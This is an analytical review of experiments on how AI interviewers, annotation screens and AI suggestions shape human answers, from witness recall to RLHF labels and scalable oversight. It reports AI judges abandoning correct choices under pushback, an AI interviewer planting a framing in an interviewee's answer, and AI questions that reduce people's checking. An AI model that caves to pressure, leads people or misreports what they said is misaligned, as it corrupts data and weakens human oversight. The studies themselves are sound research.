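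A week later, people who had used ChatCharlie for their early account recalled an average of 57 correct details and those who had spoken to an interviewer recalled 52, compared with 38 for people who had given no early account. Accuracy was 89% after the chatbot, 90% after the interviewer and 85% after no early account. The results for invented details are hard to interpret because the paper's text reports fewer of them in both early-account groups than in the group with no early account, but its table gives averages of 0.87 after the chatbot, 1.63 after the interviewer and 0.73 after no early account.

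The benefit came from recalling the robbery early, and a chatbot was one way to get people to do that. A chatbot could still be very useful because it can interview 50 witnesses in ten minutes, which an officer can't do. It would also record their accounts before they had much chance to talk to each other. A later leading question might still change what they remember, but investigators could compare the new account with the earlier one.

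People who spoke to a human interviewer were also more confident in their first accounts than ChatCharlie's users (3.5 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), but their confidence fell over the week, while that of ChatCharlie's users hardly changed. Dando and Adam suspect that a friendly interviewer can inflate confidence. If so, a plain script has the advantage of giving no accidental encouragement. Confidence didn't predict accuracy in either group, but people were rating whole accounts, so this doesn't settle the dispute about witnesses who confidently identify a face.

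*Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) describes an earlier chatbot with slightly more freedom in what it asked. It was based on two parts of the Cognitive Interview, restoring the context and reporting everything. The chatbot followed a fixed sequence of questions, but it also used key words from each answer in follow-ups such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." The NICHD protocol recommends cued invitations like these for children.

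In a test, 127 people watched a video of a man pressing a woman at work for a date and hinting at a promotion in return. Each person then used one of four text tools.

| Tool | Correct details (of 51) | Extra descriptive details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot with fixed questions | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with follow-ups in the witness's words | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

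The follow-ups clearly brought out more description, but the only statistically significant difference in correct details overall was between the last tool and the single open question, which produced the fewest wrong details. The researchers had excluded people who answered the first question with only one sentence, though these are the witnesses an interviewer would most want help with. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison. A company paid for the research, and one of the researchers had co-created Spot, a chatbot for reporting harassment that drew on the results. The paper declares both interests.

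### Why a script and an improvising model are different cases

A police force could read every question on ChatCharlie's list before using it, remove any leading ones, and know that the next witness would get the same list. But a fixed script can't cover something nobody expected. The chatbot that asked about Mike is slightly more flexible and nearly as easy to check, because the only new words in its follow-ups are the witness's own. If it picks the wrong word, the question is more likely to be awkward than misleading.

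A model that writes each question as it goes has no such list, so developers can only read a sample of its questions and hope the rest are similar. In the excerpt experiment, Järvilehto and colleagues had GPT-4 respond to each excerpt 30 times. Even with the better prompt, only about 72% of its questions for a typical excerpt were of the same type, so an interviewer that asked a good question in testing might ask a worse one at the same point in a real interview. ChatCharlie's success is therefore no evidence that a model that makes up its own questions would be safe.

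The sample also goes out of date whenever the model changes. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are years old, and a current model would probably ask more than one open question in 435. But a newer model isn't always a better interviewer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had prepared their instructions for GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. When they tried GPT-5 with the same instructions, it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o.

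### Follow-up questions in research interviews

Most AI interviewers ask about opinions and experiences. Their developers usually want them to improvise to some extent, because follow-up questions distinguish an interview from a form. It is difficult to make those questions relevant without introducing new assumptions.

One approach is to limit what the model may write. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform behind the student interviews that Guven and colleagues ran. Researchers can have it ask the main questions word for word. One component then writes follow-ups, another decides when to move on, and a third can reword a main question to reflect earlier answers. One reworded question begins, "You said that you mainly use AI to help with writing tasks". If the person had actually said they sometimes use AI for writing, the question would slightly misstate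 their answer, and many people wouldn't bother to correct it.

In the student interviews, researchers scored the answers for relevance and specificity. Answers to the AI interviewer and to the trained human interviewers both averaged 4.9 out of 5 for relevance. For specificity, answers to the AI averaged 3.5, which was not significantly below the 3.8 for answers to the humans. These scores are encouraging about how much people say, but they don't measure whether the questions were leading. If an interviewer asks a student about "the embarrassment" of seeking help, and the student goes along with the suggestion and describes some, the answer will be both relevant and specific.

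*SparkMe* gives the model more freedom and tries to guide it with a score. The score for an interview is

U = αC − βL + γE

where C is how well the interview covers the planned topics, E is how well it covers relevant topics that nobody planned, and L is its length. The other letters are weights that the researcher chooses. Every two turns, the system simulates several possible continuations, with a language model playing the interviewee, and favours the questions that it expects to raise the score most.

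The formula has no term for leading questions, although its developers say that others could add further considerations. A question that puts an interesting idea into someone's head could therefore score well. In a sample interview, a simulated lawyer described how an AI system's mistake had exposed a gap in the lawyer's research. The interviewer suggested thinking of AI as a "stress test" and asked "how do you intentionally design your interactions to maximize those moments of insight". The lawyer then used the interviewer's phrase to present the lucky accident as a method, answering, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

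The lawyer was a language model, and a human lawyer might have said that it only happened once. Still, such an answer could end up in a report as a finding about how lawyers use AI. The developers also tested the system on 70 real workers, half of whom talked to SparkMe and half to a rival system. Workers rated SparkMe's interviews as better and more adaptive, and other people in the same occupations confirmed some of its findings. Those people can judge whether an idea is true of their profession, but not whether the interviewee held it before the interviewer brought it up.

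Wuttke and colleagues relied mainly on instructions to keep their AI interviewer neutral. It asked people in Germany about migration policy and was told not to steer anyone towards a preferred answer. It began by saying that there were no right or wrong answers. The 571 people in the final sample rated it as impartial on average, and fewer than 1% of users reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. These are good signs, but Wells and Bradfield's experiment with praise suggests that people are poor judges of whether an interviewer has influenced them. The sample also excludes people who gave up before the end, some of whom may have disliked the interviewer.

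A better test would be whether the interview changed anyone's views. Everyone in this study talked to the AI interviewer before filling in a standard survey on migration. If a random half had taken the survey first, a difference between the two halves' survey answers would have shown that the interview changed people's views, though not whether it distorted them or made people think harder. This kind of comparison is about the best researchers can do, because there is no recording of an opinion to check an answer against.

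Fixed surveys can also distort answers because, as Wuttke and colleagues point out, a list of options can give people ideas they didn't already have. Someone who picks "housing" from a list of worries about immigration might never have raised it in an open conversation. An AI interviewer that starts with a broad question and follows up only on what people say could well distort their answers less than a survey does. That depends on how it words the follow-ups, so the lack of attention to leading questions is frustrating.

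The interviewer Anthropic used for its large studies is harder for outsiders to examine. According to *SparkMe*, it is a model working from a topic guide and instructions on good interviewing, and it isn't open source. The people who reviewed the plan for Anthropic's earlier interviews could catch a leading question in it, but not one that Claude added in response to an answer.

### GPT-4o and a list of common mistakes

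Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested GPT-4o against a list of interviewing mistakes. They studied interviews that software developers use to find out what people want from a product. Four trained student interviewers conducted 14 interviews about how people find things such as apartments and restaurants. The researchers then gave GPT-4o parts of the conversations and asked it to write the next question. With no advice about mistakes, its questions scored slightly higher than the interviewers' for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they were likely to get, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

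The researchers next drew up 14 common mistakes, such as using jargon, asking overlong questions and failing to clarify an unclear answer. GPT-4o and an experienced human analyst each checked 30 of the interviewers' questions for every mistake, which made 420 judgements, and they agreed on 81% of them. Where both saw a mistake, each wrote a replacement question. Online raters compared 128 pairs of replacements without knowing who had written which, and chose GPT-4o's as the better way to avoid the mistake in 87 pairs, or 68%. (The paper also puts GPT-4o's chance of writing the better question at 93.5%, but the fraction it gives for this works out at about 73%.)

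Leading questions aren't among the 14 mistakes, so GPT-4o could have won these comparisons with questions full of assumptions. One of the mistakes is failing to bring out knowledge that the interviewee hasn't put into words, and to avoid it an interviewer may have to include a guess about that knowledge in the question. A question like the earlier one about loyalty programmes could score well on all three of the raters' scales.

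The human questions all came from one analyst, and nobody answered the replacement questions. The raters judged each question's quality only by reading it. To learn whether GPT-4o's questions distort answers less than an analyst's, researchers would have to put both sets to similar people. Asking about a filmed event would be better still, because researchers could count the false details each interviewer introduced and how many of those details the witnesses repeated.

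### Police use

Researchers who test these systems mostly propose using them to assist police interviewers. Dando and Adam suggest ChatCharlie for cases where no officer is free or there are too many witnesses, with a person conducting a full interview afterwards. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from a Helsinki crime research institute affiliated with the United Nations, cites the two experiments with children in support of keeping trained people in charge. The specialist child interviewers consulted for the thesis on avatars thought children's familiarity with the technology might help build rapport, but they saw problems with using it in practice.

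ERCIM News' *Using LLMs in professional training* describes Virtual Kids, a training system in which a language model plays a child witness so that criminal investigators can practise interviewing. The developers give each character a personality and a set of memories, and have to control how readily it invents answers. Some invention could be useful here, though it would be a fault in most products, because trainees can compare the child's answers with the script and see when a bad question has produced a false answer.

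Sun and colleagues envision a more direct role, in which a model listens to a real interview and suggests the next question to the human interviewer. The interviewer could reject a leading question before the child heard it, but only if they had time to think about each suggestion and knew what the child had and hadn't said. In the experiment with ChatGPT, the assistant's job was only to read the questions out, and an interviewer who is tired or short of ideas may do much the same.

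## Experiments on wording, swapped choices and suggested labels in annotation

Most annotators answer questions on a fixed screen, so researchers can easily change one feature of it and compare the answers, much as Loftus did with her questionnaires. Researchers have reworded the question, misreported people's choices back to them and displayed suggested labels.

### Which path is better?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants how a game is scored, then had them compare short paths that a vehicle took across a grid. In the paper's simplest example, each move subtracts a point, collecting a coin adds a point and reaching the goal adds 50.

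Suppose two vehicles start on the same square and make three moves each. Vehicle A picks up two coins but drives away from the goal, while vehicle B picks up nothing and drives straight towards it. A has scored -3 + 2 = -1 and B has scored -3, so A is two points ahead. But A is now six moves further from the goal than B, and will lose six more points making up that distance. Someone who counts the points so far will prefer A, and someone who judges the driving will prefer B. The question "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify which of these to do.

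An algorithm that learns from such choices relies on an assumption about how people make them, usually that they add up the points so far. If people are instead judging the driving, they will reject the vehicle with the coins, and the algorithm may learn that coins are bad.

The researchers tested whether rewording the question would bring people's choices closer to what the algorithm assumes. They randomly assigned people to three groups of nine and varied only the question. One group answered the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which encourages people to count the score so far. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both steering questions moved answers in the intended direction, but only the effect of the "immediate outcomes" question was statistically significant, and it was small.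 The test also compared individual labels rather than people, so one unusual participant could have strongly influenced the result.

The researchers then used an algorithm to learn a scoring rule from each group's labels and checked how well a vehicle would drive by following that rule. Labels from either steering question led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the neutral one. This comparison is based on reading graphs, without a significance test.

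In a follow-up with ten people per group, the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers intended to make people weigh the points so far together with where the vehicle ended up. The question had no significant effect on this, but it significantly shifted people towards judging the quality of the decisions. The researchers had chosen the wording carefully and still failed to predict its effect, so the effects of questions that an AI system makes up on the spot are probably hard to predict too.

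Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see steering as a way to get better data. On their account, the question changes how people turn their values into a choice, but not the values themselves. The experiment supports them fairly well. Everyone had learned the same scoring, so the researchers knew the right answers, and the steered labels matched them more often than labels from the neutral question, which left each person to pick a standard. The researchers also suggest asking more than one question. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision, and an algorithm learns more from both judgments than from one.

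Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the developer does with the answer. If the developer asks people about immediate outcomes and treats their answers as being about immediate outcomes, the question is simply clearer. If the developer records only that they "preferred" A, the wording has created a preference for A that they might not have expressed otherwise. This is a real risk because preference datasets usually leave out the question. Outside a game, nobody can teach annotators the true scores first, so a developer cannot use this check to tell whether a new wording has made the labels better or just different.

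Rewording was also the weakest method the researchers tried. Showing people the relevant totals, or training them to calculate the totals, brought their choices much closer to the intended rule.

### Answers without a settled preference

Steering depends on people having values that the question can draw on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no settled preference and answer because the task requires it. In one public dataset, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

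The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion. In another 14, they thought people had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

These cases show that such answers exist but not how common they are, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified each case partly by whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about the content, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of greetings always reflect a lack of opinion is close to circular. The person who rated the greeting may have had a reason for the inconsistency, such as comparing it with different replies each time.

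For judgements of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The team picked out three pairs of prompts that it considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

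The average ratings are more informative than the extreme cases. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, because the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a gap that adding more annotators wouldn't remove. But those two prompts may not be equivalent, because only one asks to increase the reaction "rapidly". In all these pairs, the wording of the prompt people were judging changed, while the question stayed the same.

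The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers scored each annotator's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. They then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

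Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore seems to flip about one verdict in nine, rather than almost one in five. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a small panel's majority flips easily, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too.

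A more basic problem is that the inconsistency score measures how much someone's ratings differ between different prompts on a theme. A person who thinks one privacy request is harmless and another is dangerous will get a high score, and may be the most careful annotator in the group. More consistent annotators did rate prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. This is the gap between the two halves of the annotators, although the abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The gap could arise because people without settled views are too lenient, or because strict people rate everything on a sensitive theme alike.

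Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on wording, but it is too weak to add much. It had 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts, and only one pair showed a significant difference. The "approximately 13%" of participants who answered inconsistently were two people. It is also hard to see how average ratings could have moved by 17.7 points if only two people's ratings moved by 15 or more.

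### Swapped choices

Choice blindness means failing to notice that somebody has swapped one's recorded choice for the other option. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on annotators. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of their choices, a new page showed one reply and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Four times for each worker, the page showed the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." The reply they had actually picked was no longer visible. Workers did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

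In one case, annotators compared answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. One person chose a reply about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The person praised that reply for giving "specific and accurate information".

The written explanations help a little in telling whether people who didn't mention the swap had missed it or were being polite. Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly described the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer case. Another 69 described the reply the person had chosen. These people may have written from memory without rereading the page, or they may have seen the mistake and ignored it. A further 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either reply.

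Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have taken it for a technical fault or worried that complaining would cost them their pay, which would be compliance rather than blindness. But a questionnaire can also give people the idea that something was wrong. Someone who criticised the displayed reply without saying it was the wrong one was also counted as not having noticed. Even the 42 could include people who spotted the swap and explained the text in front of them because the page told them to. So people left 91% of the swaps unchallenged, but the share they didn't notice could be much lower.

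Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter for RLHF, because a person who stays silent leaves a wrong label in the data either way. That is true of the data, but, as with witnesses, a better question could still get the right answer from someone who only complied.

The 91% is also not an error rate for preference labels, because people's original clicks were recorded correctly and swapped only afterwards. Annotation doesn't usually include such a swap, but an AI interviewer might well wrongly tell someone, "You preferred the first answer because it was clearer." The experiment suggests that many people would let such a mistake pass, at least when they don't care much about the choice. These annotators probably didn't, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. In an earlier study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third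 and a half of the swaps.

A mistaken record may also change what people prefer. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and swapping people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A natural next step is to test whether annotators' preferences would shift in the same way.

### AI judges and false reports of their choices

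Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of human annotators, so Wu tested 15 such models. Each model compared two replies and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models had an advantage over the human annotators because they could check their first answer, which was still in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, four models became significantly easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly all the false statements. The paper's abstract mentions only that the rate surged to over 50%, which makes the problem sound more general than it was.

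Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time. This looks more like compliance than confusion, since many of these models had just shown they could keep track of their own choice. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have replaced, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the judges developers use now.

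### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model. Wu took 160,800 preference labels from a public dataset and randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two small reward models on each version and measured their margin, the average gap between the scores they give to preferred and rejected replies. The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half at 32.6%.

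Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the preferred reply higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

Accuracy barely moves because it depends only on which score is higher, not by how much. Suppose again that 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, which gives a best-fitting difference of about 1. If a fifth of all the labels are swapped, A keeps 58.4 of its 73 votes and gains 5.4 of B's 27, for a total of about 64. The best-fitting difference drops to about 0.57, but A still has the higher score, so the model still ranks the pair correctly.

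The 4.5-point drop is still a concern because it is about a quarter of the 17.4 points lost when half the labels were swapped. At that level, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell to chance.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful by itself, because doubling every score would widen the margins without changing which reply wins. A change in the order does more harm. With 10% of labels swapped, the model picked a different winner from the model trained on unswapped labels in 11% of test pairs. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies. The more labels were wrong, the less this selection improved the replies, and with half of them wrong it did no better than picking at random. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, and that model has faults of its own.

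Real datasets can contain errors on this scale. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

Random swaps only roughly imitate a leading question, which would push many labels the same way. Wrong labels also do more damage on some pairs than on others. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. Accuracy could be an even worse warning sign of a leading question. If annotators answered the same slanted question for the test data, the model would score well by reproducing the slant.

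### Suggested labels

An annotation screen can also show an answer before the annotator gives one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 annotators. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and five people labelled each quote.

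One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, either as a list of "Suggested tags", as a list of "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, only 40% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, as did naming AI as the author to people who read false summaries of a collision.

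The suggested labels changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccine decisions when annotators worked unassisted, applied to only 4 quotes. When they had a list of suggestions, they applied it to 19. A health department might decide to publish more statistics if it relied on the assisted labels, but not if it relied on the unassisted ones.

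Some of the added labels may have been right, because people struggle to keep 20 labels in mind and a suggestion can remind them of one they would have overlooked. The task also requires interpretation, so the majority answer among people who saw no suggestions isn't a perfect standard. The community workers who wrote the list of labels had also labelled quotes from these conversations. Comparing the assisted and unassisted answers with theirs might show whether the suggestions helped.

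It is a mistake to grade a model against labels from people who saw its suggestions, because this can raise its score without the model getting any better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues graded models with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, which made suggestions to a separate group, scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison.

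The annotators' higher agreement came partly from seeing the same suggestions, so it is weaker evidence than usual that their labels were reliable. Checking one model against another might not expose the problem, because Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) better than those of unassisted people.

Suggestions didn't save time, a benefit that might have led developers to accept some of this distortion. People took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. People with suggestions were more confident in their answers but did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they had understood the task, so their extra confidence may have come from seeing suggestions that matched their answers.

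### A task with right answers

People may be less willing to accept a suggestion that they can check. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" with the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control the mistakes.

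People caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. The low last figure could mean that people defer to AI when they don't know enough to check it, or that the rules were too hard for most people even without AI suggestions. Beck and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no group that worked without suggestions.

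One of the tables suggests that difficulty was a large part of it. The AI's suggested figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it. The other 79% wrongly told the researchers that the AI had made a mistake. People who were simply deferring to the AI would have accepted the figure.

The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some people only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work marked fewer figures as wrong, accepting more incorrect ones but also rejecting fewer correct ones. The paper presents this as a warning about mental shortcuts, but the group with the extra work was slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People were not noticeably more suspicious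 when the first three suggestions were all wrong than when they were all right.

People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better at the task, since scepticism can't be randomly assigned. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, trust in the AI didn't significantly predict false memories, possibly because sceptics could check the emissions figure in the table but couldn't watch the robbery again.

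The contrast with Schroeder and colleagues suggests the same thing. Suggestions had a large effect when people had to interpret a quote, but most people caught wrong figures when they could check them against a table. The results aren't fully comparable, though, because the quote study measured how far suggestions moved people's answers, while the table study measured only how many mistakes people caught.

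### Which questions an AI system asked

People in these experiments answered fixed questions that researchers had written. AI's role was limited to what appeared on the screen, and no AI system interviewed anyone.

| Study | What people answered | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | One of several fixed questions about two paths | Nothing |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Fixed rating scales, mostly in existing datasets | The replies or prompts that people rated |
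| Wu | A fixed choice, then a page asking for reasons | The replies that people compared |
| Schroeder and colleagues | A fixed form with a list of labels | The suggested labels |
| Beck and colleagues | "Is this correct?" | Nothing, though the screen credited AI |

The study of suggested labels most closely resembles an AI system asking a leading question, because a model chose the labels. Applying its result to an AI interviewer requires assuming that suggestions influence people about as much in conversation as on a form. The robbery experiment gives some support for this assumption, since a scripted chatbot and a survey with the same misleading questions had similar effects.

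The experiment on wording requires a different assumption, that an AI interviewer's questions would vary in ways that matter. If the interviewer asks one person which answer they prefer and another which answer is more useful right now, their replies may not be comparable, even if neither question is leading.

Applying the swapped-choice experiments to AI interviewers assumes that the interviewer will sometimes misreport what a person said and that the person won't correct it. People could find it easier to object in a chat, where they can type "No, I chose the other one", than on a form that only asks for their reasons, but they could find it harder if the interviewer has already moved on to the next question.

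## Experiments on people who check or test AI systems

Unlike most annotators, people who check an AI system's work often talk to the system first, and it may ask them questions before showing them anything to check. One experiment has measured how such questions affect the checking. No comparable experiment seems to exist for red-teamers, and the evidence about them is indirect.

### Two questions before the answer

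AI assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions about what a user needs before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half of the people two questions before answering and answered the other half straight away.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference. For example, people needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. If they chose to install it themselves, the answer might recommend that, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers planted one such violation of a requirement in two of the three answers each person saw. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the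 chat, so anyone could find the violation by comparing them with the answer.

People who answered the questions checked less, even though the questions don't seem to have been leading. GPT-5 drafted them, the researchers picked the best ones, and each offered two options with an advantage and a drawback.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
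| Time spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged: all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: answers with a breach | 39% | 52% |
| Named the breach when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (not a significant difference) |

When the answer had no breach, people who got questions also read faster (53 seconds against 76), so the time it takes to work out what is wrong doesn't fully explain the difference.

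With questions, people accepted both correct and faulty answers more often, but they don't seem to have become worse at telling them apart. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. The increase is still a problem for a developer who relies on users to catch mistakes, because people accepted 13 more of every 100 faulty answers.

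Nearly all the extra acceptance of faulty answers occurred when the breach was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision. When the breach was in one of those two, people accepted the answer unchanged 60% of the time and named the breach 23% of the time. When it was in the third part, they accepted the answer unchanged 43% of the time and named the breach 37% of the time, close to the figures for people who got no questions at all (39% and 38%).

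Acceptance may have risen because the questions led to answers that fit people's preferences better, rather than because of the questions themselves. People who said they wanted to install the lock themselves, for example, got an answer that suited them. For any part without a question, the researchers chose one of the two options at random, so an answer would match all three of a person's preferences one time in two with questions, but only one time in eight without them. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of answers without questions to 11% with them, which could directly account for at most eight of the 14 points by which acceptance rose. But a well-fitting answer could also make people less inclined to look for other faults.

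The same problem affects the comparison between parts, since only the parts with a question were sure to match the person's preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalized answer. They also suggest that people may have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options. Researchers could separate the effects of asking and personalization by having people tick their preferences on a form beforehand, so that the assistant could tailor its answer without asking them anything.

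People who got questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, which would fit either explanation. Their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly higher, but 81% of them agreed with a survey statement that the questions had made them trust the answer more. People tend to agree with statements like that, so the general measure of trust is probably more reliable.

Acceptance also doesn't reliably show what people noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each breach and asked whether people had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where people said they had, they had still accepted the faulty paragraph. Some of these reports may reflect hindsight, but some people probably saw the problem and accepted the paragraph anyway, perhaps because nothing depended on their choice. If a developer treats every unchanged answer as approved, clarifying questions could increase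 the recorded approval of faulty answers without anyone saying anything false.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Zheng and colleagues did not mention errors in their instructions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that the model they were checking was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Their work belongs to scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people judge AI outputs they couldn't reliably judge alone.

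In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. Half also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each option. When the researchers had earlier put the questions to the model directly, it had got exactly three of each person's four right.

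People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. They were right about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right, but in only 72 of 192 cases (38%) when it was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error to catch. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both.

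Reading both arguments made people less ready to follow the model. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 75% sure of the model's answer after reading both, compared with about 83% without them. People who had read both were more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Across all the questions, this group finished at 73% accuracy and the others at 69%, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly more than theirs.

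The second study is closer to an AI system asking the questions, because the model suggested what people should look into. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone first saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, also a 2023 model, whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its own answer. For a translation into Lojban, the first question on the list was about the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

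The list made no significant difference to how many questions people got right (73% with it, 74% without). In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%). This effect disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and had changed instructions and an added bonus for each right answer.

When the model was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by about the same amount, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. When the model was right, people with the list moved towards the model's answer less than the others did. The list therefore seems to have made people less sure of the model's right answers but no warier of its wrong ones.

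The problem may have been the quality of the questions. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help, though every wrong answer came with at least one that did meet that standard. A current model would probably write better questions, but it would also be right more often, which would give people more reason to defer to it.

After searching online, both groups were also more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. Someone who confirms four of the model's five claims may well feel surer of its conclusion. But the questions could also mislead people who had never seen the model's answer. A separate group of ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. If they also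 became surer of wrong answers as they searched, the questions would be at least part of the cause, though ten people are too few to be sure.

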